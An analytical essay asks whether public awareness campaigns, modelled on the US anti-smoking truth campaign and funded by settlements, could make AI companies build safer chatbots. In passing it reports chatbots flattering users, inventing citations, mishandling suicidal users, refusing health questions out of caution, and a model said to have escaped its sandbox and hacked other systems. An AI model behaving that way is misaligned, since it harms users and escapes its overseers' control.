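# Can public awareness campaigns push AI companies toward safer products?

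## What these campaigns are and how they could affect an AI company

A public awareness campaign is an organised attempt to change what many people know or do about a hazard, usually through advertising, school lessons and work with local groups. Anti-smoking campaigners in the United States have used broadcast advertising this way since the late 1960s. Some former regulators and activists now want a campaign about artificial intelligence (AI), mainly about chatbots, which are programs such as ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language. They want it to inform the public and expect AI companies to respond by building safer products, but a campaign could persuade many people without producing that response.

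Laroia and Slaiman (2026) set out the proposal in *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era*, published in July. Both had been legal advisers at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. State attorneys general, the states' chief law officers, are suing social media companies and chatbot developers. Laroia and Slaiman want the states to put part of any settlement into a "Digital Resilience Fund" once victims have been compensated. The fund would pay for advertising, school lessons, research and independent watchdogs.

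They make their argument about companies in a memo from the previous month, *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (Laroia and Slaiman, 2026). Large companies, they argue, absorb fines as a cost of doing business, and they note that Facebook's share price rose after the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against it in 2019. They conclude that "we have to change the market they operate in," and expect that people who can recognise manipulation will "demand safer products." The case for the campaign as a way to change products depends on how that demand would reach the people who design a chatbot, which the memo covers in far less detail than how to raise and spend the money.

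### Blaming the industry instead of the habit

Much anti-smoking work tries to make smoking look abnormal. Hanley-Jones, Letcher and Wood (2019), in *The profound effects of the denormalisation of smoking*, describe this as eroding a community's acceptance of smoking. Smoke-free restaurants contribute to it, as did a 2000–01 Montana campaign that told teenagers "Most of Us are Tobacco Free."

Industry denormalisation is campaigning that presents an industry's conduct, rather than the user's habit, as unacceptable. Jarman (2019) describes the tobacco version as a legal and political strategy that portrays manufacturers as a deadly industry. *The association between new graphic health warning labels on tobacco products*, a study of South Korean adolescents, states that denormalising the industry "justifies control of the supply chain."

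An early example is a California campaign whose ad "Industry Spokesman" was first broadcast on 10 April 1990. In the script, reproduced in the National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions*, a tobacco executive in a smoke-filled boardroom tells his colleagues that the business needs 3,000 new volunteers a day to replace the smokers who quit or die. He ends by saying, "We're not in this for our health." The script contains no advice to viewers about smoking.

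A campaign about AI could focus on users' habits or on the companies, and Laroia and Slaiman's plan does both. They suggest a "touch grass" message (internet slang for spending time offline) and also want to teach people about manipulative design by companies.

### The truth campaign and its money

The model for the proposal is the truth campaign, a US youth anti-smoking campaign that exposed the conduct of tobacco companies. It began in Florida, which had sued the industry to recover the cost of treating poor patients with smoking-related illness and settled in August 1997. According to the National Cancer Institute, the companies agreed to pay $11.3 billion over 25 years and to provide $200 million for a two-year programme against smoking by under-18s. They also obtained a clause barring the state from using the programme's money against them.

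The state brought more than 600 teenagers to a summit on the programme's goals. It also hired a Miami advertising agency. In *The strategy behind Florida's "truth" campaign*, the agency's president, Hicks, lists the programme's "real money" among the reasons for its success. Advertisements began in April 1998 under the slogan "Their brand is lies. Our brand is Truth." The campaigners deliberately did not say who "they" were. In some advertisements, callers phoned industry spokespeople with questions meant to embarrass them. The restriction lapsed later that year because Florida's settlement entitled the state to any better terms another state obtained, and Texas had settled without that restriction.

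National funding came from the *Master Settlement Agreement*, which tobacco companies and 46 US states reached in 1998 and which is available from the California Attorney General. It required the companies to pay $25 million a year for ten years to a new foundation, first called the American Legacy Foundation and now Truth Initiative. They also had to pay a public education fund $250 million in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years, before adjustments. The agreement barred the foundation from lobbying and from using the education fund for the "vilification" of any person or company.

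The foundation launched the truth campaign nationally in February 2000. Its chief executive, Cheryl Healton, explained the design under oath in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. Cheryl G. Healton* (2005). On the advice of a panel of youth-marketing experts, the foundation built a brand to compete with cigarette brands for teenagers' loyalty. The panel also thought teenagers would respond to evidence that adults had manipulated and lied to them, but that telling them not to smoke would do little or backfire. The advertisements therefore gave facts about deaths, ingredients and marketing in a fast, often crude style, and the foundation placed them where rebellious 12- to 17-year-olds would see them and most adults would not. In the best known, "Body Bags," young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent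 one day's deaths. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register of programme evaluations, rates the campaign "promising."

The foundation spent $104 million on truth in the 2000 financial year and $112.7 million in 2001, and Healton put the cost of an effective national youth campaign at $100 million to $150 million a year. The tobacco industry spent far more on marketing, averaging $10.7 billion a year between 1999 and 2016, mostly on price discounts, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *On 20th Anniversary of State Tobacco Settlement (the MSA)*.

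The large payments then stopped. From 2004 the companies owed the yearly $300 million only if the participating manufacturers had held at least 99.05% of the US cigarette market in the previous year. Youth Today reported at the time that the last guaranteed payment was due in March 2003 and that the education fund had supplied 80% of the foundation's money. A 2004 news report, *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost*, described the foundation as "in financial straits," and spending on truth fell to $58.9 million that year. Florida's own programme fared worse, with its budget falling from $78 million to $1 million by 2003, according to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*.

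Laroia and Slaiman write that the 1998 settlement funded this education "in perpetuity," but the agreement uses that phrase for payments that depended on the 99.05% threshold. An AI fund whose payments depended on the market share of today's AI companies would be at least as fragile, since new competitors can enter that market quickly. A fund also needs a legal basis. Federal settlement money generally goes to the Treasury, and a federal judge refused Colorado's request for a public education fund in the Google search monopoly case, partly because the state gave too few details. That ruling concerned a remedy imposed by a court, so it does not stop companies and states from agreeing to such a fund in a settlement.

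An AI campaign could also use prebunking, also called inoculation, which warns people about a manipulation technique or false claim by showing them a weakened example before they encounter it. An advertisement might show a chatbot praising an obviously bad investment so that viewers recognise flattery from their own chatbot.

### What a safer AI product does differently

A company achieves safer model behaviour through reformulation, which means changing the AI product itself rather than its advertising or public relations.

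The first is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. If a user plans to stop taking prescribed medicine and asks for encouragement, a sycophantic model encourages them, while a safer one explains the risk and suggests speaking to the doctor first.

Another is how a chatbot handles a crisis. When a user writes about suicide, a safer chatbot drops any role it was playing and gives the number of a crisis line, even hours into a conversation. In June 2026 Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, announced a mother's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of building a chatbot that put engagement ahead of responding to suicide threats.

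A more ordinary problem is that chatbots sometimes invent facts. When asked for a court ruling that does not exist, a safer model responds that it found none instead of making up a case name. Finally, protecting minors requires the company to work out which users are children and switch off features such as sexual role-play for them.

Some of these defects are harder for users to notice than others. A parent can find out whether an app checks ages, but users may not complain about flattery, because it is pleasant, or about an invented citation, because it looks like a real one. Campaigns can add the most in these less noticeable cases, but these are also the hardest, because a campaign must make people care about a defect that they do not experience as one.

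### How public pressure reaches a company

In the sales channel, a campaign affects a company through customers who leave, stay or switch. Laroia and Slaiman's talk of changing the market falls under this channel. For a campaign to work this way, it has to reach a user, who must believe it, connect the fault with a particular product, find an acceptable alternative and move to it. The company then has to work out why the customer left, and people who cancel a subscription often give no reason.

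The political channel, which runs through laws, regulators and lawsuits, can work even if no customers leave. Jarman credits tobacco industry denormalisation with helping activists win regulation around the world, including an international treaty on tobacco control. *Advocacy counterstrategies to tobacco industry interference in policymaking*, a review of published studies, found that exposing industry conduct was advocates' most common tactic, appearing in 22 papers (73%). In the Philippines, advocates held daily rallies to show how closely a new bill matched the industry's positions.

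Truth could make only limited use of this channel. Its advertisements could make voters angry at tobacco companies, but the foundation could not ask a legislator for anything, "even for its own survival," as Healton told the court.

Lawsuits also came before advertising in the history of the truth campaign, and they would in the AI proposal too. Laroia and Slaiman cite a New Mexico jury that in March 2026 imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta, Facebook's owner, for misleading parents about safety. In September Fortune carried an Associated Press report on an $18 billion Meta settlement that relies on AI to identify which users are children. Litigation produced that product change without a national awareness campaign, so supporters of a campaign have to show what advertising would add to existing lawsuits.

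Staff, investors and business customers are a third route. Florida's campaigners targeted the advertising agencies and scientists who worked for the tobacco industry. Hanley-Jones and colleagues list the exclusion of tobacco from ethical investment funds as one sign of its falling acceptability. *Understanding Community Norms Surrounding Tobacco Sales* adds the decision by CVS, a national pharmacy chain, to stop selling tobacco. An AI company could similarly lose engineers who no longer want to work there, or a hospital group that prefers another supplier. This route requires persuading far fewer people, since one large contract may be worth as much as thousands of individual subscriptions.

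### When a safeguard pays

A company gains by adopting a safeguard when the loss it avoids exceeds the safeguard's cost. The avoided loss consists of the customers it would otherwise lose, times the profit per customer, times how long they stay away, plus the expected legal and regulatory cost. As a formula:

**N × p × T + L > C**

N is the number of customers the safeguard would keep from leaving, p is the monthly profit on each, and T is the number of months they would otherwise stay away. L is the expected legal and regulatory cost that the safeguard removes, roughly the reduction in the chance of a penalty times the size of the penalty. C covers engineering, computing and any revenue lost because some users like the safer product less. Lost staff, investment and business contracts would add to the left-hand side.

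Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200,000 customers would leave for six months unless the company adds a $10 million safeguard. If each customer brings in $5 of profit a month, keeping them is worth $6 million. If the safeguard also cuts the chance of a $375 million penalty by two percentage points, it saves another $7.5 million in expectation. The total of $13.5 million justifies the cost. If the same customers would return after one month, the total falls to $8.5 million and the company is better off financially without the safeguard.

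N is easy to overestimate because it excludes people who would quit whether or not the company adopted the safeguard. A campaign that taught the public to distrust all chatbots equally might drive millions of users away from the industry and still leave N near zero for every company, because a company that fixed its product would win nobody back. To raise N, a campaign has to help people tell safer products from less safe ones. Profit per customer can also be lower than expected. If a company loses money on its free users, their departure may save it money in the short run, even if it slows growth. L is easy to overestimate too, which matters for the Facebook example. A fine for past conduct, however large, gives a company a reason to change only to the extent that the change makes the next fine smaller or less likely.

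The Truth campaign had a simpler task. It aimed to stop teenagers from smoking, so it succeeded whenever a teenager didn't start, whatever the tobacco companies did next. The companies automatically lost sales as a result. Healton cited an estimate that the industry took in $1.2 billion from youth smoking in 2002, when about 4.6 million Americans aged 13 to 17 smoked. That is roughly $260 a year per teenage smoker, and addiction might keep them as customers for decades.

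An AI campaign would usually ask for a better product instead of none, since many people find chatbots useful and want to keep using them. The "touch grass" message is the exception, but it would do nothing for people who stay online. Even a user who fully understands the campaign but keeps the same chatbot is only somewhat safer until the company changes the model. The company can try to keep that user by making the product safer or by advertising it as safer. Advertising is often cheaper, so where users can't check the difference for themselves, the threat of losing sales gives the company little reason to choose the fix.

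## Four views on whether campaigns can make AI products safer

Most people in this debate want chatbots to have better safeguards, but they disagree about who can make companies add them. Laroia and Slaiman rely on educated users, backed by enforcement. The organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI's chatbot, rely on customers, while a group of marketing specialists concerned about AI safety relies on voters. Critics hold a fourth view and argue, for three separate reasons, that campaigns can leave the public worse off.

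### Education backed by enforcement

Before Laroia and Slaiman, two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Rohit Chopra, also doubted that the 2019 Facebook penalty would deter the company, and they dissented from the settlement for that reason. Within a few years the agency was trying to reopen its privacy orders against the company over new alleged violations. On this account, the fine punished Facebook for past conduct but did nothing about the user behaviour that made its products profitable.

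Their argument has four premises:

1. Large technology companies can absorb fines, so fines alone do not change their products.
2. A manipulative design stays profitable for as long as users respond to it as they do now.
3. Well-funded education can change how users respond.
4. Once users respond differently, companies earn more by selling safer products.

Laroia and Slaiman want education in addition to enforcement, but they call larger fines and court-ordered changes "the core instruments." Enforcement could raise considerable money for education. States have won $1.4 billion from Meta over facial recognition and $700 million from Google over its app store. In a consolidated federal case, 41 attorneys general and hundreds of school districts are suing over the design of social media platforms. In March 2026, a California jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old after finding that Meta and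 YouTube had designed their platforms negligently.

State officials can often spend settlement money more freely than the FTC can, as long as the spending fits the harm in the lawsuit. Money from a case about a chatbot that endangered minors could fund school lessons, as Laroia and Slaiman suggest, or research on the chatbot's psychological effects. A settlement over deceptive data practices could fund independent watchdogs to audit models. Laroia and Slaiman concede that attorneys general may be reluctant to spend the money this way, because many of their offices run partly on settlements.

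One use of the fund would not depend on consumers switching chatbots. Laroia and Slaiman want states to share investigators and technical experts, and they expect the fund's research to identify new targets for enforcement. If that worked, the fund would influence companies through the political channel.

They cite several precedents for spending settlement money this way. Mortgage companies paid for housing counselling in 2012, Volkswagen put $2.7 billion into a trust that replaced old diesel engines, and opioid companies now pay for treatment and prevention. These precedents show that officials can earmark settlement money to repair harm, but most provide little evidence about whether education changes what a company sells. A new school bus, for example, cuts pollution whether or not anyone changes their mind.

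Two of their examples do concern education. They credit the truth campaign with helping to cut teenage smoking from nearly 23% in 2000 to under 2%, and cite research finding that it kept 300,000 young people from becoming smokers in a single year. They also credit Finland's media literacy programme with making the public unusually resistant to propaganda. The evidence in both cases is about what people did or believed. Neither example includes a company that made its product safer in response, so the fourth premise is supported only by reasoning.

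The third premise would be doubtful if smoking fell as quickly among teenagers who rarely saw truth advertisements as among those who saw many. The fourth would be doubtful if tobacco companies that lost young customers turned to discounts or new addictive products. Education could still protect the people who learned from it, but the plan would no longer be a way to change the products.

### Customers who can leave in ten seconds

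QuitGPT asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and delete the app. It spread early in 2026 after news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. Common Dreams reported that calls for a boycott grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US Defense Department. Trump had just ordered the military to stop using products from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had refused to let its Claude chatbot be used for domestic spying or to make final decisions to kill.

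QuitGPT's organisers call ChatGPT's lead over other chatbots "fragile" because OpenAI is losing market share and loses far more money than it earns. They add that ChatGPT's users tend to be young and progressive and that many have never heard of the alternatives. If so, telling people about Claude and Gemini would persuade some of them to switch. The organisers also hope that making an example of one company will deter the others.

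In *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, which the Irish Examiner reprinted from the Guardian in March 2026, the historian Rutger Bregman argues that successful boycotts are narrow and easy. In 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, targeted only the city's buses and stayed off them for 381 days. People who boycotted Nestlé from 1977 or Bud Light in 2023 had plenty of other brands to buy. Campaigns against Facebook and Amazon failed, he thinks, because leaving Facebook meant losing photos and groups, and many Americans could hardly manage without Amazon. Cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds, and Bregman considers the alternatives just as good or better.

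A parallel campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, does worse by that standard. In it, the marketing professor Scott Galloway asks people to drop services from ten technology companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's losses could make it more sensitive to a boycott. A company that depends on investors for cash may worry about subscriber numbers more than the revenue they bring would justify, especially if it plans to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has reportedly taken a first step towards doing so, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. But its investors already cover billions in losses and can also cover the small additional loss from a boycott, which weakens the boycotters' argument.

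The bigger difficulty for product safety is the boycott's demand. QuitGPT's organisers list harms that come from the product itself, including sycophancy, emotional dependence and psychosis, but they promise to end the boycott when OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump, Republicans and the industry's own political fund. OpenAI could meet that demand without changing the model. Few people who left over a donation would come back for a less flattering chatbot, so N, the number of customers a safeguard would keep, could stay small even if the boycott grew large. The Montgomery boycotters, by contrast, objected to how the bus company treated its passengers.

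Easy switching also means that a user who leaves in ten seconds can return just as quickly. If most people who cancelled soon came back, the boycotters' case would weaken, whatever the boycott achieved in its first weeks. It would also weaken if switching were harder than Bregman thinks, for example because users value their chat history or because an employer chooses the product. The general claim that customers can discipline AI companies over safety would fail if protesters ignored safeguards when they picked their next chatbot.

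### Public concern that turns into law

The Seismic Foundation is a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by two of its staff and two outside co-authors, presents a theory of how a campaign could change policy. Its central idea is salience, or how highly the public ranks an issue among its concerns. Most people tell pollsters they favour strong rules for AI, but they rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When an issue ranks low, elites and lobbyists usually decide the outcome.

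A campaign should therefore raise the ranking by focusing on whichever harms people already worry about. Legislators under that pressure could require safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues expect such rules to reduce catastrophic risks as well, even if a narrower scandal prompted them.

They advise against leading with human extinction. They argue that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge in the paper's limitations section that nobody has directly shown that the explanations apply to messages about AI.

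The paper does test the messages themselves. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The aim was to learn which messages would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition. The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages each time, and saw each message about three times on average. Forcing a choice stops respondents from rating everything highly, a common problem with ordinary rating scales. A score of zero means that people picked a message as the most compelling about as often as the least.

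Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also scored well, with the least variation between them, and those about weapons scored modestly. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

The ranking is limited evidence about political action, because some message has to come last in a MaxDiff survey even if all of them work, and respondents didn't have to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about threats to jobs but rarely connected them to politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Job loss may therefore be a poor theme for getting laws passed, even though it scored highest.

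It would be a worse way to get safer chatbots, since a law about layoffs would not make a model flatter its users less. The theme of children fits much better. Focus group participants kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. But the message closest to sycophancy, which began "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real," did badly and pulled the average for mental health below zero. Its storytelling style may have been the reason, but a campaign about flattery would still need a better message.

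Google searches followed a similar pattern. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 open letters on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers covered Raine's death. That time, the death and a lawsuit drew attention to the issue without any paid advertising.

Trippenbach and colleagues also used a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries to look for the people most likely to act. One promising group, which they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, protests more than average and worries about losing work to AI. Its members are also keen AI users, so they may be more willing to sign a petition than to cancel a subscription.

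Later testing supports including catastrophe in campaign messages, provided that it comes last. Engagious, a US research firm, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women turned dials to record their reactions to messages. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a sequence that worked with all of them. The sequence starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moves to an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox," the isolated environment meant to contain it, and hacked others, and it ends with future catastrophes. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, reaches the public through online video creators. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap."

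The public backlash against social media companies, known as the techlash, led to new technology laws. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, draws mixed lessons from it. Legislators reacted to crises with blunt laws, such as Germany's NetzDG on illegal online speech. Companies took years to cooperate, and platforms carried Islamic State material for a long time before they set up a formal way to share the digital fingerprints of terrorist content. Vykhrest, who once worked on safety at TikTok, adds that safeguards cost far more and work less well when companies fit them after launch instead of designing them in. If so, public pressure is most valuable before a company has settled its product's design.

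Trippenbach and colleagues have a related worry that campaigns could get no further than shallow measures such as age restrictions and parental controls. But an age limit that works still changes the product and protects minors, so a campaign could disappoint someone concerned with catastrophic risk and still produce safer model behaviour.

Their account would look wrong if legislators passed strong AI rules while the public still ranked the issue low, or did nothing once the public ranked it high. It would also be much less relevant to products if companies responded to new laws with paperwork and didn't change their chatbots.

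### Remedies that shift the burden to users

Behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent years on small interventions to help people choose better, and now think that emphasis was a mistake. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), they distinguish between looking for the causes and cures of a social problem in individuals (the i-frame) and looking for them in the rules and institutions around those individuals (the s-frame). For obesity, a calorie label is an i-frame measure and a sugar tax is an s-frame measure.

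Chater and Loewenstein's best-known example is the carbon footprint. In the early 2000s the oil company BP promoted the idea that each person should measure and reduce their own emissions, and in 2004 nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator. Campaigners and government agencies then built their own calculators, and behavioural scientists tested ways to help households save energy. Chater and Loewenstein see the same pattern in obesity, pensions and plastic waste. Companies present a problem as one of personal responsibility, researchers help individuals cope with it, the results disappoint, and the companies keep lobbying over the rules, which matter more.

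They argue that individual remedies usually achieve little. They cite an analysis of 126 trials by two US government "nudge units," covering 23 million people, in which the average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges in academic journals. They also argue that such remedies crowd out better ones. In experiments that Loewenstein ran with David Hagmann and Emily Ho, people who heard about a green energy nudge became less willing to support a carbon tax. Support for the tax rose when the researchers explained how little the nudge would do. In Japan, households randomly assigned to report their own energy saving also supported a carbon tax less. This crowding out may be modest, however, since a meta-analysis they cite found that taking environmental action reduces support for policy only slightly.

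Digital literacy lessons closely resemble the financial literacy lessons that the paper criticises, though the paper is not about chatbots. The legal scholar Lauren Willis, whom Chater and Loewenstein quote, argued that financial education blames people for their losses and deflects calls to regulate the market. Similarly, a teenager who has taken a course on spotting flattery still talks to the same flattering model, and its maker can point to the course as evidence that it acts responsibly.

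This objection applies to Laroia and Slaiman's "touch grass" advice, but much less to industry denormalisation through advertisements about manipulative design. Chater and Loewenstein themselves mention that governments have tackled smoking with both individual measures, such as gruesome labels on packets, and systemic ones, such as taxes and smoking bans.

Chater and Loewenstein received many published replies from fellow specialists. They list Michael Hallsworth, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler among those who found their concerns misplaced or overstated, and report that a much larger number backed the central idea. Critics object that government nudge teams use behavioural research to improve laws and taxes, not to replace them, and that many policies don't fit clearly into either frame. Another reply is that systems rarely change until many people demand it.

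Sunstein criticised the paper using Albert Hirschman's list of stock arguments against reform, such as "futility," the claim that a reform will make no real difference. In *The rhetoric of reaction extended*, Chater and Loewenstein use the same list and give examples from resistance to systemic change, such as the argument that any fossil fuel a country leaves unburned will be burned by a less scrupulous one.

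*Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), a response to commentators, argues that behavioural science should help build public support for systemic reforms that powerful interests oppose. That comes close to what the Seismic Foundation wants a campaign to do, so the paper objects much more to teaching users to cope than to campaigning itself.

The worry about crowding out support for regulation would fade if learning to spot manipulation by chatbots made people more eager for it. The carbon tax experiments also suggest that, as a precaution, a campaign could tell viewers plainly that their own vigilance will not fix the product.

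### Warnings of extinction that help the industry

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making, published a different objection in April. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, starts with the cigarette executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the findings directly. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to the enormous harm their products might do one day.

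Talk of losing civilisation to AI could help the companies by making discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and by suggesting that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them. Kayser-Bril supports this claim with a sequence of events. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. Months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

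The timing fits, but European politicians had other reasons to loosen the Act, including fear of falling behind the United States and China. Kayser-Bril does not insist that there was a conspiracy, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed that a story worked and used it. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which counts against part of the argument. The experiments do not refute the claim about policy, because legislators with crowded timetables may behave differently from survey respondents.

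The objection affects what a campaign should be about. A campaign for better handling of suicidal users would give companies no distant danger to talk about instead. A campaign about extinction is more open to the objection, though by this summer Engagious could present an AI model's escape and hacking as something that had already happened. Kayser-Bril's argument would be weaker if lawmakers who took up extinction risk went on to strengthen the rules on present harms, or if AI companies lobbied hard against laws on catastrophic risk, since they would then be opposing the agenda that supposedly protects them.

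### Messages chosen because they alarm people

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks the campaigners are too effective. In the letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He points to a large British study in which warnings about extinction largely failed. Messages about AI in warfare and environmental damage did better, and those about jobs and children moved people to act. He expects many such messages, whether or not the danger justifies the alarm.

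He argues that alarm then leads to bad laws. He says oil companies spent years promoting fear of nuclear power, and that the resulting lack of reactors led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution. He worries that a single state could pass a law that holds back AI development everywhere, and he supports a White House proposal for federal rules that would override such laws. He would limit harmful applications of AI instead of its development.

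Trippenbach and colleagues' advice gives his view some support. They recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be," knowing that people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall an example. A campaign that followed this advice could leave parents with an exaggerated idea of the danger even if every story was true. Still, testing a message does not make it false, and the truth campaign combined marketing advice with facts about deaths. Campaigners can avoid the problem by publishing how common a harm is alongside the story.

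Like Kayser-Bril, Ng accuses big AI companies of exaggerating danger for gain, which he says they do to block free open-source rivals. His remedy would still allow much of what a campaign about chatbots might ask for. He supports limits on applications in principle, and giving a suicidal user a crisis line number is such a limit and would not slow research. The nuclear comparison fits poorly here because a chatbot with better safeguards is still on sale, while an unbuilt reactor produces no electricity.

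Ng's warning would be overstated if public pressure led to rules that reduced harm without reducing use of the products. It would be more convincing if frightened companies made their chatbots useless for sensitive subjects, for instance by refusing all questions about health.

### The questions in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much alarm a good cause can justify, but much of it depends on five questions of fact.

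1. Did anti-industry campaigns reduce youth smoking and vaping by themselves, apart from higher prices and new laws?
2. When those campaigns hurt tobacco and vaping companies, did the companies make safer products or put their effort into marketing and lobbying?
3. Do people who learn to spot manipulation in an experiment still spot it weeks later, in ordinary life?
4. Do users choose safer AI products, and pay for them, when they can tell the difference?
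5. Has public pressure so far changed how AI products behave, or only the companies' publicity and politics?

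## Did anti-industry campaigns reduce youth smoking and vaping?

The proposal for an AI campaign assumes that well-funded education can change how people respond to a product. The best test of that assumption is the anti-tobacco truth campaign, which was big enough and lasted long enough for researchers to look for its effect in national surveys of teenagers. They found a smaller effect than campaigners tend to suggest, and an experiment that varied the amount of truth advertising between communities did not detect an effect.

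### Measuring a dose of advertising

Researchers who evaluate a television campaign rarely know which teenagers saw which advertisements. They do know how much advertising each area received, which they measure in gross rating points (GRPs):

**GRPs = percentage of the target audience reached × average number of exposures**

Sims, Salway and colleagues (2014), in *Effectiveness of tobacco control television advertising in changing tobacco use in England*, give the example of 400 gross rating points (GRPs) in a month, which could mean that every adult saw four advertisements or that half of them saw eight. Dividing GRPs by 100 gives the average number of exposures per person, including people who saw none.

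The measure gives every teenager in a city the same number, even those who never watch television. Its advantage is that a teenager's opinion of smoking cannot affect it. When researchers instead ask teenagers whether they remember an advertisement, those who already dislike smoking may have paid more attention to it, which can make the advertisement seem to have caused an opinion they held before seeing it.

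### The estimate for truth

Matthew Farrelly and four co-authors published the best-known evaluation of truth in 2005. According to CrimeSolutions, they used data from 1997 to 2002 from Monitoring the Future, a survey of about 50,000 American students in the eighth, tenth and twelfth grades every spring. They counted students as smokers if they had smoked in the past 30 days. Each student's dose of truth was the total gross rating points (GRPs) its ads had accumulated in the student's television market, one of 210, between the launch in February 2000 and the survey date. Students surveyed before the launch had a dose of zero. The researchers then tested whether students with a higher dose were less likely to smoke.

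They were, with an odds ratio of 0.78. If 20% of students smoke, the odds of smoking (smokers divided by non-smokers) are 0.25. Multiplying by 0.78 gives 0.195, or about 16% of students smoking. The timing also fits a real effect, since the researchers found little difference in spring 2000, a few months after the launch, but a clear one by 2001.

The researchers used this result to estimate how many students nationwide would have smoked without the truth campaign. Smoking among students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, a drop of 7.3 percentage points. Without the campaign, they estimated, it would have fallen to 19.6%, a drop of 5.7 points. The 1.6-point difference is about 22% of the total decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers by their estimate.

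This figure compares the number of smokers in 2002 with the number expected without the truth campaign. It is therefore the total effect of two years of advertising, although Laroia and Slaiman present it as the effect of a single year.

Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009), in *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, used annual interviews with the same 8,904 people, aged 12 to 17 when the study began in 1997, to track who started smoking. An extra 10,000 gross rating points, or about 100 exposures per person over several years, was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting. Among 20-year-olds who had not smoked before, 6.8% started, compared with an estimated 8.5% without the campaign. The researchers calculated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 adolescents from trying a first cigarette by 2004. The number kept from becoming regular smokers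 must be lower, since many people who try a cigarette never take up the habit.

### What else was reducing smoking

Youth smoking peaked in the mid-1990s, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, so it was already falling when the truth campaign began. On the 2005 estimate, more than three-quarters of the fall between 1999 and 2002 would have happened without the campaign. It is still unclear whether truth caused the remaining fifth or so, or whether something else that happened in the same places at the same time did.

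Higher cigarette prices may also have reduced youth smoking, since the companies raised prices after the 1998 settlement and several states raised tobacco taxes. A price rise that reached every market at once cannot explain why students smoked less in markets with more campaign advertising, but differences in state taxes could. The 2005 study therefore controlled for each state's inflation-adjusted cigarette price and tobacco-control spending, students' family background, and the income, education and population of each television market. CrimeSolutions still advises caution, since school programmes and local laws on selling tobacco to minors could also have affected the results.

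Differences between urban and rural areas are harder to rule out. Urban communities tend to have fewer smokers and stronger feelings against smoking, and they also received more truth advertising. A comparison between markets could therefore show less smoking where there were more advertisements even if the advertisements did nothing. Farrelly, among others, has pointed this out in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009). Adjusting for a market's population deals with part of the problem, but controls can't cover every difference between places like Chicago and rural Montana.

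The evaluators also had ties to the campaign. Healton, the truth foundation's chief executive, co-wrote the 2005 study. This is a reason to give weight to studies with different results, though it doesn't mean the estimate is wrong.

In *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021) followed students who were in twelfth grade between 2001 and 2015 and checked one or two years later whether they had started smoking. Among 7,502 who had never smoked, those from markets with more advertising from the truth campaign and state programs in the previous 12 months were no less likely to start. There was also no difference in who took up daily smoking.

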